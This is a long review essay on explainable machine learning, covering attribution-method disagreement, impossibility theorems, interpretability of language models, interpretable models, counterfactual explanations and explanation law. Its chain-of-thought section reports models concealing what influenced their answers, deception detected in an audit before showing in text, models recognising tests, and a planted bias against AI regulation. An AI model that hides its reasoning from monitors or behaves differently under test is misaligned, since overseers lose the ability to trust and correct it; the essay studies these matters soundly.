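For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

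The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same place among their top 11 less than 10% of the time. On images, much of the agreement depended on how finely the methods divided the picture. LIME and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored larger regions and had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

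To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, about half from academia and half from industry, pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted whether a criminal defendant was at high risk of reoffending. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked examples with varying levels of agreement.

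A third of the reasons people gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory, its stability or how recently it was published. In another third, people said the explanation matched their intuition. This is worrying because intuition can favour the wrong explanation. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would have looked fine under any explanation that pointed to the wolf, and a user who trusted her intuition would have rejected the correct explanation, which pointed to the snow.

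Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve conflicts between explanation methods. That percentage is based on 14 people who said they had met the problem in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but nobody in it had a well-established procedure to follow, and the mathematics suggests that this wasn't because they were unfamiliar with the literature.

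### Why a score of zero can mean anything

One participant preferred integrated gradients to SmoothGrad because it provably satisfies certain axioms, or mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that these properties can make a method worse at answering the questions people usually ask. Kim co-wrote both this paper and the one on randomisation.

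The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, in a model whose features don't interact, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

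With a single feature it is easy to see what goes wrong. Completeness then fixes the score at

φ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, which is also the average over the baseline. Her income gets a score of 0, but the formula doesn't include the effect of a small change in her income. The model's output could rise steeply around her income, fall steeply or stay flat, and in each case different outputs for people with very different incomes could keep the average at 60%. Two models that treat her and everyone like her identically can also give her income very different scores.

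Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any behaviour near an input and any score, some model combines the two, provided that the class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, and the baseline includes examples some way from the input. Someone who has only the scores therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss at deciding whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output depends on the feature locally at all. The reverse error occurs in the loan example with two sufficient conditions, where the guarantor's Shapley value is 0.5 but removing the guarantor changes nothing.

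People do draw such conclusions from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

A theorem about all possible models doesn't establish whether explanation methods fail on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in nearly every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. All these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, so they become less reliable as models gain the complexity that made people want explanations.

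Their alternative is to ask the model directly. To find out whether small changes in a feature matter, make small changes and record the outputs. If f cannot change faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting a change of at least ε within a distance δ after n random queries is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, a change of 1% in the output and a range of 5% in the feature, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features varied together, the number rises to roughly 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features. That is affordable for a small model and hopeless for every pixel of a photograph. It also requires the user to decide what she wants to know before she starts, which Bilodeau and colleagues consider an advantage.

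### From pixels to the insides of language models

By the early 2020s many researchers had turned from scoring inputs to interpreting the components of language models, and they soon met a similar problem. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical essay, recounts a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model. Researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. When they repeated the search on another dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated the neuron were quite different and did not fit the pattern.

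Researchers can label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most, and they label the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way. These labels can mislead because every dataset covers only part of the language. If a neuron responds to a combination of properties, its top sentences in a collection of encyclopedia articles will share whatever form that combination takes in encyclopedias. An analyst could check the label against a second dataset, or against sentences that activate the neuron only moderately.

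Explanations of whole mechanisms can be just as narrow. AI Frontiers also describes a 2023 study in which Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, carried out one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible. Slightly changing the task's format made these components less effective, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

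Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would do better than single neurons. But in March 2025, Google DeepMind reported that probes using the autoencoder's features were worse at detecting harmful intent in user prompts than a simple probe trained directly on the model's activations. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

One likely reason is that an autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. A probe on the raw activations can still use the information that the autoencoder drops, but a probe that sees only the autoencoder's features cannot. If so, the features may describe the model accurately but leave out something it represents. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a filter for harmful requests, because the ordinary probe works better and takes less compute. It matters more to someone who hopes to list everything a model represents.

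Steering faces a similar challenge. If a vector corresponds to a concept, adding it should make the model's output express that concept. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared interpretability methods on this task with prompting (asking the model) and fine-tuning (training it further on suitable examples). According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning often did better.

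This is weaker evidence against faithfulness than it may seem. Prompting has a large advantage because developers train language models to follow instructions. A prompt can also make the model bring in a concept where it fits, whereas an added vector affects every word. A vector could therefore represent a concept correctly and still be a poor way to control the model. But Orgad and colleagues are right that comparisons with simple baselines help keep researchers' claims in check. If researchers claim to have found the part of a model that controls some behaviour, and nobody can use it to control that behaviour well, the claim needs other support.

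### Is the chain of thought a faithful account?

A language model can also explain itself. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-explanation as any justification a model produces for its own output. Claude's mistaken account of how it added two numbers was a self-explanation given after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it, so one might expect it to be more reliable.

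To test whether a chain of thought reports what influenced a model's answer, researchers need to know of something that influenced it and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

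A reader of these chains of thought would usually have come away with the wrong reason for the answer. But the test is hard because a model can use a hint without writing any working. For a long calculation or a complicated plan, a model that cannot do all the work internally has to write out the intermediate steps. Chains of thought can therefore omit some influences and still be quite informative about difficult tasks. However, some of the behaviour that monitoring most needs to catch is easy, such as typing a false figure into a file, which takes little planning. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the Jacobian lens picked up signs of deception before the model's text showed any.

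The chain of thought may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This problem is separate from unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought can be accurate but too terse or odd for a monitor to follow. Either way, a safeguard that takes almost no extra effort is getting weaker, and developers who rely on it will have to keep measuring how much it catches.

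### Checking an explanation against the model

Afroogh and colleagues think that explaining a black box afterwards is a confused aim. They argue that if the explanation matched the model completely, it would be as good as the model, and the model would no longer be a black box. If it doesn't match completely, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

An explanation can leave out much of what a model does and still be accurate about the rest, just as a street map can be right about the streets while leaving out nearly everything else about a city. Users need to know which claims an explanation makes and whether those claims are true of the model, and researchers can often find out. For example, Nanda and colleagues used five cosines to explain how a network does modular addition. Their account left out some of what the network did, but the omitted part did not help it add correctly.

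Most explanations of large models fall far short of this standard, but some have passed at least one test. Gradients and GradCAM passed the randomisation tests. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a very small change in an input. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

Sparse autoencoders are easier to defend as a way to find unexpected problems than as detectors. To train an ordinary probe for harmful intent, a researcher must already suspect harmful intent and have labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs neither. In AuditBench, its features helped the investigator discover the bias against AI regulation. The feature's label need not be exactly right in such a case, because the investigator can then question the model and train a probe for whatever turns up. This argument holds only if someone follows up. It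 also gives no reason to prefer an autoencoder where a method that needs fewer resources would have raised the same suspicion, as black-box tools did for that bias.

The strongest test of an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the source tag on the Ferrari, and Anthropic did it with the last-digit component inside Claude. In both cases a wrong explanation would very probably have failed this test, because few other explanations predict that change.

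Interventions that have no effect are harder to interpret. In the model that needs only one of its two inputs, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, which suggests that neither matters. Large networks have a lot of this redundancy. AI Frontiers notes that models often behave much the same even after researchers remove entire layers. So when removing a component has no effect, the component may have been doing nothing, or another may have taken over its work. In the two-input model, deleting both inputs reveals the redundancy, because the output drops to 0. But a thousand components form 499,500 pairs to test, and the backup may involve more than one component.

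## Is good test performance enough, or are reasons needed too?

Checking whether an explanation is true of a model can take more work than checking whether the model's answers are right. A developer might therefore skip the explanation and deploy the model if it does well on many cases with known answers. Some prominent researchers and philosophers think this is the right approach for most purposes.

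### Why tests might be enough

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2018 interview that regulators should judge AI systems by their performance and not insist on explanations. If there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, he said, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. A network that can do it relies on an enormous number of learned weights, so there is no short answer to why it detected a pedestrian. He also thinks that people can't explain most of what they do and make up a story if pressed.

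This argument is good for images but weaker for a bank or hospital whose model uses a few dozen columns of numbers, because there may be a simple rule for such data that nobody has looked for.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes the same general view and adds that few people share it. One argument for it is that the law punishes people for what they do, not for what they think. But we also expect people to be able to defend their decisions with reasoning that others can follow. Even if a judge writes her reasons after making up her mind, an appeal court can check whether they support the verdict.

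Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, sided with testing in a debate at the 2017 NIPS conference on whether interpretability is necessary. According to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022), he claimed that people offered a perfectly interpretable model that is 90% accurate or a black box that is 99% accurate always choose the black box. He concluded that they "just want some sort of reassurance from the working model". The black box would make a tenth as many mistakes, but LeCun was assuming that the model works well in the conditions where people will use it. The main dispute is whether a test can establish this.

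LeCun also mentioned aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. The philosopher Alex John London has developed this comparison furthest. *“Just” accuracy?* recounts his view that opaque decisions are "commonplace in medicine", where knowledge of causes is often incomplete. Lithium is another example, since doctors still don't know exactly why it stabilises mood.

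London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. He concludes that doctors should trust careful trials over explanations. He also calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease.

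The comparison with drugs supports a more demanding test than developers usually run. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and see who recovers. In an ordinary test of a model, developers compare its predictions with old records kept out of the training data. This doesn't show what will happen once people act on the predictions. London asks for trials that compare a system with standard care before doctors rely on it, and for rules that restrict it to the tasks for which it has passed. His position is therefore stricter than the view that good test performance is enough.

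### Is interpretability only a means?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a black box problem to solve. According to Pedeferri's summary of her argument in *Against Interpretability* (2021), people ask for interpretability because they want something else, such as fairness, privacy or reliability. Krishnan argues that they should pursue those goals directly, using whatever works best, and that interpretability may be only one tool among several.

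Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. If you ask someone why she gave an answer, you don't want to hear which of her neurons fired. Similarly, a complete account of the activations that led a network to refuse a loan would explain what caused the refusal, but it might not tell the applicant whether the refusal was reasonable.

Her proposal works well in some cases. COMPAS is a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* notes that COMPAS was equally accurate for Black and white defendants but wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants. Researchers could find this by comparing predictions with outcomes, without an explanation of how the program worked.

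But they had to decide which errors to count. The program was similarly accurate for the two groups overall, but its false alarm rates differed. A developer generally cannot satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once, so the advice to "test for fairness directly" is incomplete until somebody chooses a measure. Krishnan herself says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

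### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to treat low-risk patients at home and keep hospital beds for the others. A neural network was the most accurate, but they decided not to use it. Caruana explains why in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017).

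One of the less accurate models consisted of readable rules, and it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but when Caruana's team asked them about the rule, they said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that sent them home as low-risk would have deprived them of that treatment.

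Some invented numbers show why an ordinary test would miss the error. The records give the death rate among asthmatics under the care they actually received:

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, hospital) × P(hospital | asthma) + P(death | asthma, home) × P(home | asthma)

Suppose 95% of asthmatics went to hospital, where 4% died, and the other 5% stayed at home, where 24% died. Their overall death rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24%, or 5%. If 11% of patients without asthma died, a model that learns these rates will rank asthmatics as low-risk.

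The model's prediction also holds on new records from the same hospitals, where about 5% of the asthmatics died. A larger test would only confirm it. A more cautious model that gave asthmatics a 15% risk would score worse, although it would be safer to use. The error appears only when the hospital acts on the predictions and sends asthmatics home, where 24% of them die.

A valid test would have had to estimate P(death | asthma, home), but the records contained very few such patients, and those few may have had unusually mild asthma. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would have revealed the danger, but some patients would have died. Inspecting the rule revealed the danger sooner and without harming anyone.

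London replies that the model was correct about the risk of dying under standard care, but that the team would have been wrong to use it to decide who needs that care. He thinks the case shows why people should work out which decisions their data can support, and then use a model only for those. Caruana partly agrees. He says an insurance company that wanted to forecast deaths should keep the asthma pattern, because its forecasts would be better.

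London is also right that someone could have anticipated the general problem without reading any rules, because every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment. But it would have been hard to guess which patients were in danger. About twenty years later, Caruana's team trained a new kind of readable model on the same data and found that chest pain and heart disease also seemed to lower the risk, presumably for the same reason. The team had missed this in the 1990s because the rule-based model had learned no rules about these conditions. The team now believes the neural network had learned all three patterns.

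Caruana's team inferred what the network had learned from other models trained on the same data, without examining the network itself, so the case is better evidence for using readable models than for trying to explain opaque ones. Recognising that the asthma rule was misleading also took doctors, because people without medical knowledge might have mistaken it for a discovery.

### Objectives that nobody can write down in full

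In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) describe in general terms what went wrong in cases like this one. They agree that many systems need no explanation, such as programs that place advertisements, sort post by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding. In such systems, either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so much in real use that they can trust it even if it is imperfect.

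Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much and allow for it. When a problem is incomplete, something that matters is missing from the calculation, and the resulting error doesn't show up in any figure. The model in the pneumonia project was meant to predict death accurately, while the doctors wanted to keep patients alive. These aims conflicted for patients with asthma, and the accuracy score measured only how well the model predicted death.

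Doshi-Velez and Kim give several other examples. Developers may design a system to lower patients' cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the medicine. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness precisely, or may protect the groups it has thought of but miss a bias against another. Nobody can list, let alone test, every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. In each case, a person who reads an explanation of the system's output may notice a consideration that the developers left out.

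This claim is closer to Krishnan's than it first appears. Doshi-Velez and Kim also treat interpretability as a way to check for other properties, and they note that researchers who defined fairness or privacy formally made rapid progress without it. The disagreement is about how often people can define what they want well enough to test for it. They can for sorting post, but they clearly can't yet for a general-purpose language model, which should be helpful, honest and harmless in conversations its developers have not imagined. Some models also recognise tests, which further weakens the evidence from testing.

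An incomplete objective is a reason to want an explanation, but the available explanations may not reveal what the objective leaves out. If a method produces similar saliency maps for trained and untrained networks, a developer who relies on it may become more confident without being better informed.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects the choice LeCun offered. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that where a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should design the model from the start so that people can follow it. She thinks explaining a black box afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practices.

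LeCun's example assumes that the readable model is much worse. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, says there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between readability and accuracy. Part of the argument concerns the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that fit a dataset about equally well. If this set is large, it would be surprising if every model in it were complicated, so someone who searches it may find a simple one that gives up little or no accuracy.

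Her best-known example is again the prediction of crime. COMPAS is proprietary and can use more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. The alternative is a list of rules that a computer selected from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

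and otherwise it predicts no arrest. On these data, the list and COMPAS were about equally accurate, each right roughly two times in three.

So there was no 99% model to choose. Hinton's argument also fails here, since a simple rule did as well as the complicated program. A readable model may well be unfair, but its faults are easier to see and discuss. The list's first rule covers a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Many people would object to that, and they can do so because they can read the rule.

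Caruana takes a middle position. He says that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to understand, but that his newer models are as accurate as the best neural networks on the pneumonia data. They are generalised additive models, which calculate the risk p as a sum of separate contributions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

The constant b is the starting point, and each f is a curve or a pair of values that a doctor can look at and edit. Suppose a patient's other characteristics add up to −2.1, which corresponds to a risk of 11%. If the model has learned a contribution of −0.8 for asthma, her risk falls to about 5%. A doctor who sees this can replace −0.8 with +0.5, which raises the risk to about 17%.

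The edited model would do slightly worse on the old records, because they do contain the pattern it no longer follows, but it would be a better guide to who needs a hospital bed. A model can therefore score lower on a test and still be better, if the test measured the wrong thing.

Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other columns carry some of the same information. The model can learn the pattern through them, and then there is no asthma term left to edit. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* describes the same difficulty with sex and race. If an insurer removes a protected characteristic from a large dataset, a model can often reconstruct it from variables that seem neutral.

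It is odd that so few people use readable models if they are often this good. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people don't try to build one, mainly because it is harder than building a model that is only accurate. A developer who wants only accuracy can run a standard program. To find a short list of rules that is also accurate, a computer has to search an enormous number of possible lists, and someone has to judge whether the result makes sense to its users. The developer does this extra work, but most of the benefit goes to defendants and patients.

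Some think post-hoc explanations are still useful when no readable model is available. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help a doctor and a model make better decisions together than they would without it. Researchers can test this by giving some doctors the explanations and others only the predictions, then comparing their results. Blackman reviewed the arguments about medical AI in 2025 and found a convincing case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This distinction seems reasonable, though a doctor who is short of time may approve whatever the model recommends, in which case involving her makes little difference.

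### Why the remedy doesn't yet reach language models

Rudin's examples mostly have columns with plain meanings, such as age and number of offences. A language model receives fragments of words, and each fragment's contribution depends on the surrounding text. No fixed curve could give the contribution of "bank", which may mean a lender or the side of a river. The model also produces a long text, with thousands of possible fragments at each step, whereas the rule list outputs only "arrest" or "no arrest".

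One approach is to keep the neural network but try to make it readable by having each part stand for one concept. *Interpretable Machine Learning* calls this disentanglement and lists it among ten open challenges. The survey treats even partial disentanglement as unsolved when the concepts haven't been labelled in advance, and nobody could label all the concepts for a model trained on much of the internet.

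*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) notes that nobody has yet settled which formal conditions make a model interpretable for a given person. Without agreed conditions, a computer can't search for interpretable language models the way it searches for accurate ones.

Developers can sometimes split a decision between an opaque model and a readable rule. A bank could use a language model to read an applicant's documents and enter her income and debts in a form. The bank would then apply a readable rule to the form. The model's reading would remain opaque, but a clerk could check each entry against the documents. This works for decisions that people can reduce to a form, but it doesn't help with a model that gives medical advice in conversation or writes software.

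### Reasons owed to a person

Some people think that a person is owed reasons even if explanations don't lead to better decisions. *“Just” accuracy?* argues this against London, claiming that procedural fairness demands an explanation when a hospital uses AI to allocate scarce treatment. A patient who doesn't get a bed may want to know that the hospital considered her case properly, and she can't learn that from a report that the system is usually right.

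*The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* reaches a similar view about prices. In an old-fashioned pricing table, customers can see every factor that raises a premium. They can then challenge the premium, although seeing the factors doesn't make it fair. Customers can't do this with most opaque systems, however accurate those systems are on average.

Consider a lender that gives each applicant a score of

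S = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in current job

with income and debt in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant earns €32,000, owes €12,000 and has been in her job for one year. Her score is 64 − 36 + 4, or 32, so the lender refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have had to be different. She is 18 points short, and any of these would have been enough:

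| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of €41,000 instead of €32,000 | 82 − 36 + 4 = 50 |
| Debt of €6,000 instead of €12,000 | 64 − 18 + 4 = 50 |
| 5.5 years in the job instead of 1 | 64 − 36 + 22 = 50 |
| Income of €35,000 and debt of €8,000 | 70 − 24 + 4 = 50 |

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this form in 2017, with European data protection law in mind. A program can find them for a neural network as well, by trying different inputs and looking for the smallest change that gives the desired outcome:

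minimise d(x, x′) subject to S(x′) ≥ 50

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ the altered data, and d the distance between them. The lender doesn't have to look inside the model, and anyone who can run it can confirm that the explanation is true.

The advice depends on the choice of d, though. In euros, paying off €6,000 of debt is a smaller change than earning €9,000 more. But suppose incomes typically vary by €15,000 between applicants and debts by €6,000. Divided by these spreads, the change in income is 0.6 and the change in debt is 1, so adjusting for spread would favour earning more. Neither measure accounts for which change she would find easier, so it would be better to give her several options.

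She can use the explanation to plan, for instance by paying off some debt before she applies again, or to object to the decision. If she owes only €5,000 and the lender has recorded €12,000 by mistake, her correct score is 64 − 15 + 4, or 53, and she should have had the loan. She can discover the mistake without knowing the formula, as long as she learns that debt mattered and that the lender thought she had too much.

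Using the explanation to plan is riskier, because it is true of the model on the day of the refusal, and the lender may replace that model before the applicant has saved the money. The explanation also treats the inputs as separate, though changing one can change another. If she takes a better-paid job to raise her income, her years in the current job go back to zero and she loses 4 points.

Doshi-Velez and Kim would call this a local explanation, because it covers a single decision. Someone who suspects the lender discriminates needs a global explanation, which covers the whole model, or at least the results for many applicants.

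### What the law requires

Few practitioners cite compliance as their reason for explaining models, but lenders in Europe and the United States do have legal duties to explain. None of these duties requires a full account of the model.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a right to an explanation.

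The Court of Justice settled much of that argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is more or less a counterfactual explanation.

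The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court did not accept that this automatically defeats the customer's right. A company that makes such a claim must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for them to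 2 December 2027.

American law is older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse-action notice that states the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, so a lender with an opaque model has to find out what they were. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In the example above, a notice might list "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment". The official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she might not learn that a debt of €6,000 would have been acceptable.

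*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) argued that the law can reasonably demand explanations of this limited sort. The main question in a dispute is usually whether a decision-maker used some criterion properly. A court can often answer it without a complete description of the system, just as it can question a loan officer without studying her brain. This partly answers the worry that explanations would reveal trade secrets or force lenders to use less accurate models.

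*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues that a law demanding a short and accurate explanation of a whole model could be impossible to obey. For a model f, let κ_f(δ) be the complexity of the simplest explanation with error at most δ. If a regulator demands an explanation with error below δ and complexity below k, and k is smaller than κ_f(δ), no such explanation exists. The paper applies the same reasoning to any rule that requires "full explainability" without specifying how much error is acceptable.

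The counterfactual avoids this problem because it makes no claim about the rest of the model. The statement that the applicant would have got the loan with a debt of €6,000 is exactly true, and it would be just as simple if the lender used a network with a billion weights. But a lender could give every applicant a true counterfactual and still discriminate. If it required a higher income from people in certain postcodes, those applicants would learn only that they had earned too little. To detect this, a regulator would have to compare applicants from different postcodes, or run the model on the same application with only the postcode changed.

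## How do developers use explanations, and what limits the priority they give them?

When a law requires a lender to give reasons for its decisions, the lender's technical staff have to produce them. This work is usually seen as secondary. In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) observe that research papers tend to focus on fairness, ethics and trust, while people who apply models often care mainly about performance. Interviews and surveys partly support this. Many developers use explanations, but mostly to find faults in their own models, and they seldom show them to the people the models affect.

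### Explanations that stay with the engineers

The best-known evidence comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools, and the interviewers asked what they would want from such tools. The other 30 or so came from about 20 companies, universities and non-profits, and described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explainability than the typical organisation.

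Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in working systems. The readers were machine learning engineers in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None of the readers were borrowers, policyholders or people whose posts had been deleted. All the techniques that organisations had deployed explained single predictions. Some interviewees had studied ways to explain a whole model, but only in research.

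One organisation helps banks explain their credit models. Before a model is deployed, risk analysts look at its Shapley values to check that it relies on the features a person would use. Customer support staff can refer to the same values when someone asks about a decision, but the organisation had not yet shown them directly to applicants. Doing so may not help applicants much, because a typical explanation attributes 55% of the decision to the applicant's age, which she can't change.

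A second organisation analyses video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used heatmaps (saliency maps) to discover a fault in a network trained to detect raised cheeks. The network was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But the engineers had 100 million frames and found no useful way to combine the heatmaps, since an average of highlighted pixels is meaningless when the mouth is in a different place in each frame. To judge whether a driver is drowsy, the company therefore trained separate networks to detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and fed their outputs into a simple model that people can read.

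One insurer wanted to explain its prices to customers, but the method it chose didn't work. It planned to tell each driver which past drivers had most influenced their premium, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output. The calculation took too long to run while a customer waited. When the insurer ran it anyway, it kept returning the same few very unusual drivers, who had influenced everyone's premium.

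Other organisations withheld explanations because these might reveal private training data or because experts disagreed with them. Several treated the expert's opinion as the correct explanation and used explanation tools to find where the model departed from it. This is a sensible way to look for faults, provided the engineers remember that an expert can be right about the world and still be wrong about what the model does.

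Bhatt and colleagues see a gap between practice and the goal of transparency, because almost all the people who use explanations are engineers. Biecek and Samek would not call this a failure. They distinguish explanations for users, which have to be simple, from explanations for developers, which have to be faithful and may be as complicated as an expert can handle, and they think researchers have neglected the second kind. A driver benefits from a detector that developers improved using heatmaps, even if she never sees one. This is a fair answer when the purpose is to improve the model, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

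### A survey of people who use the methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 papers and found many new methods but few formal definitions. In 56% of the papers, researchers claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, but only 11% included a study with human users to test whether the explanations were useful.

They then surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods and asked each about a recent project. Most questions allowed more than one answer.

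| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to debug or improve a model | 52.9% | 18 |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 8.8% | 3 |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% | 10 |
| Did not know how to check the quality of the explanations | 44.1% | 15 |
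| Had trouble fitting the method into their workflow | 38.2% | 13 |
| Found that the method helped moderately or significantly | 76.5% | 26 |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that practitioners have no use for explanations. Only one person said the method had not helped at all. But 15 of the 34 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven of the 26 who found a method helpful could not tell whether its explanations were any good.

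A doubtful explanation can still help an engineer by sending her to a part of the data she would have ignored, where she may find a fault. But a method can also feel helpful while misleading its users. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted the interpretability tools they used. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite that study as a warning that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse.

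They also warn of selection bias, because people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked at universities and only six in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about commercial developers. The low figure for compliance may also reflect who answered, since university researchers seldom have to satisfy a regulator. The people in finance whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed said that regulation required them to put every model through an internal audit before using it.

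Nine more respondents had used only interpretable models, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left them out of the main results. Seven of the nine said the models had helped significantly, and the other two said moderately. This is consistent with Rudin's argument for interpretable models, though nine people are too few to prove much. Three of the nine also said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

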